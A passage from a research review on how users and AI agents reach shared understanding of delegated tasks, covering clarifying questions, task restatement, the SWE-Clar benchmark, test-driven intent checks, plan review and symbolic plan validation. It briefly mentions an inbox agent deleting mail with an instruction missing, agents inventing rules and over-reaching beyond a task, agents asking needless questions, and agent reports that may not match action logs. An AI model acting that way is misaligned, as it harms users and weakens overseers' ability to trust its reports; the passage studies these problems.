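| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
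|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents told the goal early did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, but most of the benefit of telling them was gone by 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful for longer, until about halfway. This is plausible, since an agent can do a lot of work before it needs a particular file. But the evidence for this on MCP-Atlas is a three-point advantage at the halfway mark, from 28 combinations of task and model.

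The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none. This was true of inputs on MCP-Atlas, possibly because a very late message disrupted work that was going adequately. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, telling the agent the goal after 90% of the run still raised success from 46% to 71%. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little visible difference. The safest conclusion is that an agent should settle its goal within the first few steps, and that a user who spots a misunderstanding late should usually still speak up.

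The researchers then let three models decide for themselves when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each of the simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, long after the best time to ask about a goal. GPT-5.2 asked most often but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, against 11% for Claude, though the models differ in many other ways. Newer models have superseded all three, so the rates are out of date, but the spread still suggests that an agent's silence may depend more on how readily the model asks questions than on how clear the request is.

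Data from real use are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data don't show how often this happens, because they count the questions Claude asked without measuring when it should have asked.

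### Training agents to ask better questions

A good question asks for information that matters to the task and that the user can provide. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions in software repair. They removed different kinds of information from descriptions of real bugs and measured which omissions were associated with failure. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, although the ranking was statistically uncertain. They also compared questions that the original bug report could answer with ones it couldn't. Users can generally share an error log or say which version of the software they run, but few can say in what order its internal components execute.

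They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions before a separate agent started coding. They rewarded questions that were specific to the bug, did not repeat information already in the incomplete report, could be answered from the full report, and covered the kinds of information that mattered most. They tested it on 250 bug reports with information missing, and a language model that could see the full report played the user.

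| Questions written by | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, a difference too small to mean much. Its main advantage is that it got about the same result with 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They attribute the drop to useless exchanges cluttering the agent's context, so a bad question may make the agent less likely to succeed as well as waste the user's time.

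By the study's measure, only about 37% of each system's questions were answerable, for both CLARITI and GPT-5. The measure may be too strict, because a real user can sometimes look up things that the bug report doesn't mention. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI did better by not asking any questions.

### The burden on the user

Answering questions takes up the user's time, and an agent that asks ten about a small task saves its user very little. Some researchers now account for this in their measurements. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts how many turns of conversation an agent needs to obtain each missing detail. Among eleven coding agents, all since superseded, the average ranged from about 1.5 turns to 2.4. The measure leaves out details that the agent never obtained, so a low number is a good result only if the agent also found most of what was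 missing. The quickest agent had obtained 95% of the missing details by the end of the conversation, but its first message identified only 66%, so some gaps are likely to remain if a user allows only one round of questions.

An agent can often find missing information without asking. Existing tests may show how a program should behave, and old orders may show which delivery times a manager accepts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between searching, asking and working on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it raises the chance that the answer isn't there. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search would find it 60% of the time if it were there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance for the next search falls to 17%, and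 after two it falls to 8%, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

In this model, the agent can also keep working after it submits a question, doing whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do may therefore do best to ask early, so that the user can reply in the meantime. The best choice also depends on whether one person supervises several agents, because a question that one agent could have answered itself delays another that needs the user. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that took these delays into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the agent knows its chances of finding the answer and that whatever it finds is correct.

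That last assumption is the weak point in the case for inference. In TiGanEval, the most common mistake in handling the evidence was inventing a rule and defending it. Agents can also infer too much. A working retry has to check whether an order has already gone through before charging the customer again, but it doesn't require redesigning the shop's whole payment system, even if the agent has found good reasons to do so.

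When a step is easy to undo, the agent can state what it has inferred and carry on. For example, it might write that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so the retry will check for an existing charge first. The user can read this in a few seconds and object if the agent is wrong, but their silence doesn't show that they agree.

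## Testing whether the agent has understood the task

A user who doesn't want to rely on silence can have the agent show how it understands the task. Suppose the faulty function in the repository example adds up an invoice and is sometimes a cent off. Old programs expect the total as a whole number of cents, such as 1999 for $19.99. A tempting fix is to switch to exact decimals and return 19.99, but then every old program would be wrong by a factor of 100.

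The weakest test is to have the agent repeat the request. If it writes back "fix the invoice bug and keep it backward compatible", the user learns little more than that it received the words. That can still be useful in a long session. If Summer Yue had asked her inbox agent to list its instructions before it started deleting, she might well have seen that one was missing. But if the user never mentioned the old programs, the agent can repeat the request perfectly without knowing about them.

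A restatement in the agent's own words reveals more than a repetition of the user's words. If the agent says "I'll correct the rounding, and existing programs will still get a whole number of cents", the user can see what it thinks compatibility requires here. If it says "I'll correct the rounding by returning exact decimals", the user can stop the agent before it makes the change.

The user can also ask about a case the request left out, such as what an old program will receive for an invoice of $19.99. An agent that means to return 1999 and one that means to return 19.99 should give different answers, even if both would describe their fix as backward compatible.

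Finally, the agent can write such cases itself, as examples or tests, and the user can accept or reject each one. The user can then run the accepted tests on the finished code, which isn't possible with a sentence. But one test covers only one invoice, while a sentence about existing programs covers all of them, so it makes sense to ask for both.

### Readback and teach-back

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it back and the controller listens for differences. This catches a misheard runway or altitude only if the controller notices the error. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) studies whether speech recognition could catch the errors that controllers miss. It names uncorrected readback errors as one cause of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't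 be.

Readback suits aviation because pilots and controllers share a standard vocabulary, which means much of the risk is mishearing. A user and an agent have no such agreement about what a term like "backward compatible" covers.

Teach-back in medicine resembles asking an agent to restate its task. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to say what they understood, corrects any mistakes and checks again. According to *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, this lets a doctor find and resolve misunderstandings during the conversation.

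The evidence for teach-back is mixed. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Teach-back* that earlier research had shown gains in patients' knowledge and self-care. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* also found fairly consistent gains of this kind, but less consistent results for hospital readmissions. However, *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their care partners that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis did find improvements in confidence and in following health advice, though with low or very low certainty. These reviews mostly measure what patients know and do afterwards, not how many misunderstandings the clinician caught, so they are a poor guide to how many misunderstandings an agent's restatement would expose.

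### Explanations and echoes

A good explanation may also deserve less trust when it comes from a language model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept, but this may not hold for a model.

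One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. All seven models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. Still, the study shows that we have to measure how well a model's explanations predict its behaviour, rather than infer it from experience with people.

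An agent can restate a delegated task well without understanding it, because the request supplies much of the wording. For example, it can promise a backward-compatible fix without knowing that any old programs exist. A restatement in different words is only slightly better evidence of understanding, because language models are very good at paraphrase.

Questions about new cases are harder to answer by repeating the request, because the request doesn't contain the answers. A question that requires a specific answer, such as "What will an old program receive for an invoice of $19.99?", is a better test than "Will old programs still work?", which invites a yes. An agent could still answer correctly by guessing, or because most projects work that way, so a few varied questions are better than one.

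### How SWE-Clar separates understanding from delivery

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used questions like these to measure an agent's understanding separately from its finished work. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers, and picked out the requirements that mattered for delivery. These became 512 questions with reference answers, and each requirement also got its own acceptance tests. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the materials were consistent.

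Each task then goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It can read the files and put as many questions as it likes to a simulated client, but it can't start building. The client is a language model that knows the full requirements and answers only what the agent asks. A supervisor model reviews every reply before the agent sees it.
2. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the software freezes its context, meaning the request, the conversation and whatever the agent learned from the files.
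3. One run starts from this context and builds the software, with no more help from the client. The task counts as delivered only if the software passes every acceptance test.
4. A second run starts from the same context and answers three to seven questions about the requirements. It can read files but can't change them or run anything. A judge model gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for one that is right but leaves out something important, and 0 for one that contradicts the requirement or has no real content. A general promise to follow the requirements earns nothing.

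The runs must be separate because the agent can infer a requirement from a question. From "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?", it can infer that some don't. If it saw this question before building, it might produce better software than its own understanding would have allowed. Asking afterwards in the same run would let the agent look up the answers in its own code.

An ordinary user has no reason to avoid this leak. If a question about old programs makes the agent think of them, the fix will probably be better, although the user learns less about what the agent would have done unprompted.

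The table gives the results for all nine models. The understanding score is the average grade on the questions.

| Model | Understanding score | Requirements built correctly | Whole tasks delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 88.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 86.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 84.4% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 85.9% | 55% |
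| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 82.4% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 82.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 82.7% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 77.8% | 39% |

Much of the gap between Astra's 87.5% for understanding and its 67% for delivery comes from the scoring, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. Counted by requirement, Astra's software was right 88.5% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Astra often knew what to build but failed to build it.

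Both models delivered far more tasks when they could ask the client questions. Luna delivered 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. With the full requirements, both models scored above 93% for understanding but still failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so misunderstanding was far from the only cause of failure.

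The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later got it wrong 3% to 6% of the time and only partly right another 2% to 15%.

Letting the agents ask questions while they built the software made the results worse. Luna's delivery rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with newer answers, but they didn't test this directly.

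### What a correct explanation predicts

Across the nine models, understanding and delivery have a correlation of 0.89, so models that explain requirements well also tend to build good software. This doesn't show that a model's explanation of a particular requirement has any bearing on how well it builds that requirement, because a more capable model would do better at both anyway.

The results for individual requirements are more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent. The next table, calculated from the joint results in the SWE-Clar paper, shows how often the software met a requirement, grouped by how the same model had answered the question about that requirement.

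| Answer about the requirement | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 86% |
| Partly correct | 87% | 73% |
| Incorrect | 68% | 40% |
| All requirements | 89% | 77% |

A wrong answer is a useful warning, especially from the weaker model. But a correct answer from Astra only raises the chance that it will build the requirement properly from 89% to 90%. Astra's software failed on about 57 of the 512 requirements, and Astra had explained about 39 of those correctly, so a user who looked only for wrong answers would have had no warning of most of the failures.

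Across the nine models, 6% to 8% of all requirements were explained correctly but built wrongly. In one of Luna's tasks, the program had to reject malformed data with an error but accept a valid empty history. Luna explained this correctly, but its code began by converting its input into a list. This turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared.

For 2% to 6% of requirements, a wrong explanation was followed by correct software. Incomplete explanations followed by correct software were much more common. For example, one explanation from Luna omitted what a filter should do when nothing matches, but Luna's program correctly returned an empty result.

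Some of these mismatches may be due to chance. The explanation and the software came from separate runs, and a model can work out a requirement in one run and miss it in the next. With one run of each kind per task, the data can't show how often an agent understood a requirement and then failed to act on it.

GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, the supervisor and the judge, and was also one of the nine models tested. As supervisor it sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. Revision turned 46% of those from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, so the review helped. But a model is likely to overlook mistakes that it would make itself, and a judge may accept a misreading that it shares. Luna didn't obviously favour its own answers, which got the lowest understanding score. The judge couldn't affect the delivery scores, which came from automated tests. However, GPT-6 Astra helped write both the questions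 and the tests, which is a reason not to make much of its lead on both measures.

### Tests as restated intent

SWE-Clar had reference answers to compare with the agent's. An ordinary user has to think of the right questions and judge the answers alone. Some researchers have therefore had the model propose cases, so the user only has to say whether each one is right.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for short programs. On one benchmark, one to five answers from a simulated user raised the accuracy of OpenAI's early Codex model by 22 to 38 percentage points. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) then tried the method, called TiCoder, with people.

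TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every candidate. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly between passing and failing. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If two of five candidates pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is 0, and showing the test is pointless because approving it would eliminate no candidates.

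Suppose the user asks for code that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. If the user says this is wrong, TiCoder discards the candidate programs that keep duplicates.

In the study, 15 programmers had to find the correct program among five suggestions, or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without help.

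One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it. Others had to fill in the answer themselves, and half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

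### Finding the cases that matter

TiCoder can ask about an ambiguity only if its candidates disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that models often settle confidently on one reading of an incomplete request, and that this reading can be wrong. In the invoice example, if every candidate returns decimals, no test will distinguish them on that point, so TiCoder won't ask the user about it. Making the model's output more random helped only a little. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, it reduced the share of tasks with this problem from 38.5% to 32.4% on one benchmark.

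*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gets around this by creating the disagreement deliberately. A model first lists the points that the request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only on that point, then looks for an input on which they give different results. With the invoice bug, the user would see 1999 and 19.99 side by side and choose one. The choice is then used as an instruction to the agent and a test of its code.

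Mitsui tried this with two models on 40 small tasks, each with one planted ambiguity. The method found an input that separated the two readings in 92.5% of the tasks, and produced a test that captured the intended reading in 85% for one model and 90% for the other. Ordinary generated tests did much worse. Of 600 test suites that models wrote from the same requests, 42.7% had no test that could distinguish the two readings, so software based on the wrong reading could pass every test in those suites.

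The form of the question also affects how accurately people answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour. One question asks whether a table with several rows for the same user should produce one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, but only 64.1% when they had to give the right output for a specific input. The tool chooses the options so that each candidate program fits exactly one of them, so, like TiCoder, it can't detect a misreading that every candidate shares.

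Even when the user accepts every test or rule, the set may be too weak to rule out a wrong program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for the shared-elements task that had two rules: every item in the result must appear in both lists, and no item may appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Both rules are true of the right answer, so a user who checked them one at a time would probably accept them.

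One way to find such gaps is to alter a correct result and see whether the specification rejects the altered version. This requires results known to be correct, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say what those are. He also lists changes to existing software as an unsolved problem, where the user's intent includes the current behaviour that should stay the same, as with the invoice bug.

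In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) studied people adding features to an existing codebase. Their tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit, and writes a set of tests for each answer. Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another, with the same underlying model. Afterwards they described from memory how their software behaved. On average, 4.7% of what they described was wrong after using Aporia, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. This measures whether the users understood what the agent had built, which is the part of common ground that SWE-Clar doesn't cover.

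The tests themselves probably contributed little. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests the assistants produced, and they relied much more on Aporia's list of decisions, which they could skim. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. A yes like that gives the agent little evidence that the user agrees with its reading of the task.

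## Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

An agent can restate the invoice task correctly, including the detail about whole cents, and still go about it in a way the user would refuse. It might plan to correct the rounding function, recalculate every old invoice in the live database and email the customers whose totals changed. The restatement covers only the aim, while the plan also shows the means, the order of the steps, side effects such as the emails, and roughly how long the work will take. Recalculating ten years of invoices, for example, takes longer than editing one function.

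An agent's plan can be wrong even when the goal is clear. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The agent has no obvious reason to ask where to shop, and the user might not think to mention it before seeing the plan.

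### Planning together

Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. When the user enters a task, a lead agent asks a question if the task seems unclear, then drafts a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. For example, if the user wants a file listing recent papers on a topic, the plan might have a browsing agent find the papers in step 1 and a coding agent write the file in step 2. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and the agents start only when the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent later decides the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one and asks for approval again.

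The steps are in ordinary English. A plan written as a computer program could express loops and conditions exactly, but Mozannar and colleagues chose English because users find programs harder to understand.

Twelve people tried the system. Seven edited plans before running them, usually to add personal preferences, which an agent can't easily guess. Three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes. One said they were lenient about the plans because they were new to the system and didn't know exactly how it worked.

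The researchers also ran the system on a benchmark of general research questions, with a language model playing a user who had inside information about each question. Success rose from 30% to 52%. But the simulated user could also help during the work, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so the result doesn't show how much reviewing the plan contributed.

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have similar plan modes. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the plan as specifying which files the agent will modify and how. The developer can ask for revisions before the agent starts, and some tools also let them edit the plan directly.

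The plan is also an instruction to the agent, so a bad one can do harm even if no human reads it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans helped and poor ones led to worse results than no plan. This may partly explain why plan mode didn't help in TiGanEval, where agents often planned for only some of the requirements.

### What a plan leaves out

A careful reader can find a missing step, a misplaced step or an unwanted side effect in a plan. But a plan short enough to read leaves out most of the exact values the agent will use, and many errors are in those values. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) examined 717 runs in which they rated the agent's plan as fully correct. About a third still failed. In 49% of the failures, the agent chose the right tools but gave at least one of them a wrong argument, such as the wrong date or account.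 In another 48%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have prevented any of these failures.

A plan also can't include facts the agent has yet to discover, such as a product being out of stock. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another developer said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A plan that overlooks such a constraint can look as good as a sound one.

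The reviewer has a better chance of catching a misunderstanding if the plan states the agent's assumptions. Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that instructs the agent to list its important assumptions and mark which ones it has evidence for. The plan also lists the sources that the agent could not reach, so a developer who knows about the wiki can see that the agent never read it.

### Why plausible plans mislead people

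The study by He and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether people notice a bad plan. Their analysis covers 248 people who worked online on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. Three of the agent's six draft plans were flawed. One group had no control over the agent. A second could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, and a fourth could do both. Everyone received a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

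The table compares the group with no control and the group that could only edit plans. The trust column, calculated from the study's results, shows how many people in the first group thought the plan could lead to a correct outcome.

| Task | Flaw in the draft plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Both exchanges in one step | 89% | 0% | 10% |
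| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the card number | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Change an alarm | None | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book return flights | None | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so trust barely depended on whether the plan was good. He et al. suggest that people were misled because every plan was clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

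The flaws were also hard to see without knowing how the agent worked. The currency plan looked complete because it listed both exchanges, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet few people applied it. The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no tool for that. In the run shown in the paper, it sent the repair request a second time instead.

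The study's measure somewhat overstates how badly people judged. It counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, but the credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because the unedited plan never worked and 89% trusted it. But that flaw depended on a quirk of one old agent, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The more general finding, that people trust a tidy plan whether or not it is right, is more likely to hold.

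Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help. It made a statistically significant difference to the results of only two tasks, improving them for the currency exchange and worsening them for the alarm. People who edited the three sound plans lowered the plans' average quality and reported more mental effort and frustration than people who accepted the plans without editing.

The trip to Japan shows why approving a plan isn't enough. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, however, the success rate was 56% for the group with full control and 54% for the group with no control.

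### Newer experiments

Two studies from 2026 used much better agents. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a plan mode for Microsoft Excel. The agent asked clarifying questions, then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which people could edit or run partway. People made fewer corrections afterwards than with an agent that started work immediately, and they preferred the plan mode. But the finished workbooks did not differ notably.

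Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Waypoint lets the reviewer comment on a particular passage, reject an assumption or add a test that the work must pass. The developers made more requests with Waypoint, 83 against 54, and the difference was largest for the requests that probably matter most, those for tests or other evidence (20 against 6) and those that corrected or added to the required behaviour (15 against 7). But reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint, against 8 with the ordinary plan mode.

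The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, although they did no better on a three-question quiz about the project and the plan. A quiz that short could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a review tool that raises confidence without raising understanding could worsen the problem that He and colleagues found.

The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans and also build the features 16 times without a plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the behaviour the original requests called for. When requests are this clear, a current agent apparently doesn't need a reviewed plan to meet the tested requirements. The review more likely helped through what the developers added, such as showing how many days remain before the program permanently deletes a bookmark.

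### Asking another model to criticise the plan

People read plans selectively, so it makes sense to have software check them too. The simplest way is to give a language model the request and the plan, and ask whether the plan covers the whole request and respects the user's constraints, and whether the agent can carry out each step.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, measured the effect of such a critic. One model wrote a plan, a second, the critic, checked it for missing parts, impossible steps and steps that depended on something not yet done, and a third carried it out. The critic approved the plan unless it found a concrete defect, and the planner could revise it up to twice. The table shows the success rates on MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of short tasks with software tools. The same model carried out every plan.

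| Planner | No critic | GLM-5.1 as critic | GPT-5.4 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 was the better planner of the two. As a critic, it raised the weaker model's success rate by 14 percentage points, but it gained nothing from criticising its own plans. The weaker critic lowered the stronger planner's success rate by 5 points, presumably because its criticism led the planner to abandon good plans. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth adding only if it could have written a better plan itself. That fits most of these results, though GLM-5.1 also gained a little from criticising its own plans. The evidence comes from only a few pairs of models.

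The best combination of planner and critic cost about 4 cents per task, less than having GPT-5.4 write the plans with no critic, because checking a short plan takes less work than writing one. On a set of questions about financial documents, adding a critic raised accuracy from 53% to 63% at about the same cost.

Another way to measure a critic is to count the flaws it finds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. One study tested four language models as judges of plans for physical tasks. At best, the judges found 90% of the errors and raised no false alarms. But the reviewers rated this study at high risk of bias, and limited testing in a single domain was common among the studies with that rating.

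A critic that sees only the request and the plan can't check for requirements the user left out, such as one about the old programs. It also can't check values the agent hasn't chosen yet. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, therefore check the output of each step as the agent works. Their system derives constraints from the request at the start and tests each output against the relevant ones. It can catch a wrong date when the agent produces it, but only after the agent has carried out the step.

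### Replaying the plan symbolically

A symbolic validator checks a plan against a set of facts that represents the world, without relying on a model's judgment of the plan. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The validator starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and then updating the facts. The plan passes if every precondition holds when the validator checks it and the goal holds at the end.

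*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. An action *a* is allowed in a set of facts *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that all its preconditions are in *s*. Afterwards the set of facts is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) contains the facts the action makes false and add(*a*) contains those it makes true.

Suppose an agent has to correct the totals of old invoices in a database that is running at the start. The goal is that the totals are correct, a backup exists and the database is running again. The agent proposes these four steps:

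| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the database | running | stopped | running |
| 2. Back up the invoices | running | backup exists | nothing |
| 3. Correct the totals | stopped, backup exists | totals correct | nothing |
| 4. Restart the database | stopped | running | stopped |

The validator rejects the plan at step 2. Step 1 passes but leaves the database stopped, and the backup program works only while the database is running, so the precondition of step 2 fails. Many people would approve this plan because it sounds prudent.

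Swapping the first two steps fixes the plan. The agent makes the backup while the database is running and then stops it, so both preconditions for correcting the totals hold. After the restart, the facts are "running", "backup exists" and "totals correct", as the goal requires.

Unlike a critic's approval, this guarantees that the agent can carry out every step in this order and that the formal goal will hold at the end, provided the description of the actions and the starting facts is right. The formal goal must also match what the user wants. If it doesn't require whole cents, a plan that stores 19.99 instead of 1999 will pass. The description can also be wrong. For example, if the disk is full, the backup may fail even though step 2 is described as creating one.

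Someone has to write the formal version, and language models have been poor at this. Dantas and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on translating planning problems from English into PDDL, the usual formal language for them. Of its translations, 96.1% followed PDDL's syntax, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model preserved the meaning in 34.2%. Current models may well do better, but a validator can't detect a wrong translation, so a plan that passes may still be wrong for the original problem.

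Shrestha and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving less for the model to translate. Their system, CGAP, automatically builds the description of the actions from the list of tools and the inputs each one requires. The language model only has to identify which results the user wants, and an ordinary planning program works out the steps. In tests with three models, CGAP beat a standard agent by up to 28.9 percentage points.

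CGAP also shows that a plan can be valid without specifying every call or which data each call should use. If a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday, the agent must make seven calls to look up two cities and two dates and then fetch three forecasts. The validated plan has only five, because it records that coordinates are available but not which city they belong to. The plan would still be valid if the agent used the coordinates of Paris for Nice. CGAP addresses this while the agent works by requiring it to cite a source for every value and having a model check each result. But as the researchers acknowledge, a check after the call can't undo an action aimed at the wrong target.

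### How long a plan these methods can handle

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. A realistic software task may take hundreds. None of the studies they reviewed had applied model checking, which exhaustively searches everything a system might do, to tasks of that length.

A computer can easily replay a single fixed plan, even one with hundreds of steps, but checking every way that events might unfold is hard. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion. AgentProof, a checking tool, can check workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but someone must lay out the whole workflow in advance. It found structural defects in 27% of the 18 workflows its developers tested, so the check is worth running where it applies.

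Most agents choose their actions as they learn more, so the full sequence doesn't exist when the user approves the plan. For these agents, formal checking currently suits short procedures with well-understood tools, such as the database correction. On longer tasks, the software has to repeat the check as the plan changes. CGAP does this by searching for a new plan whenever a call fails or doesn't return what the next step needs.

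## Comparing the plan, the actions and the agent's report

After the agent carries out a plan the user approved and reports on its work, there are three records to compare: the plan, the action log and the agent's report. Only the log is independent of the agent, so agreement between the plan and the report is weak evidence that the work happened as described.

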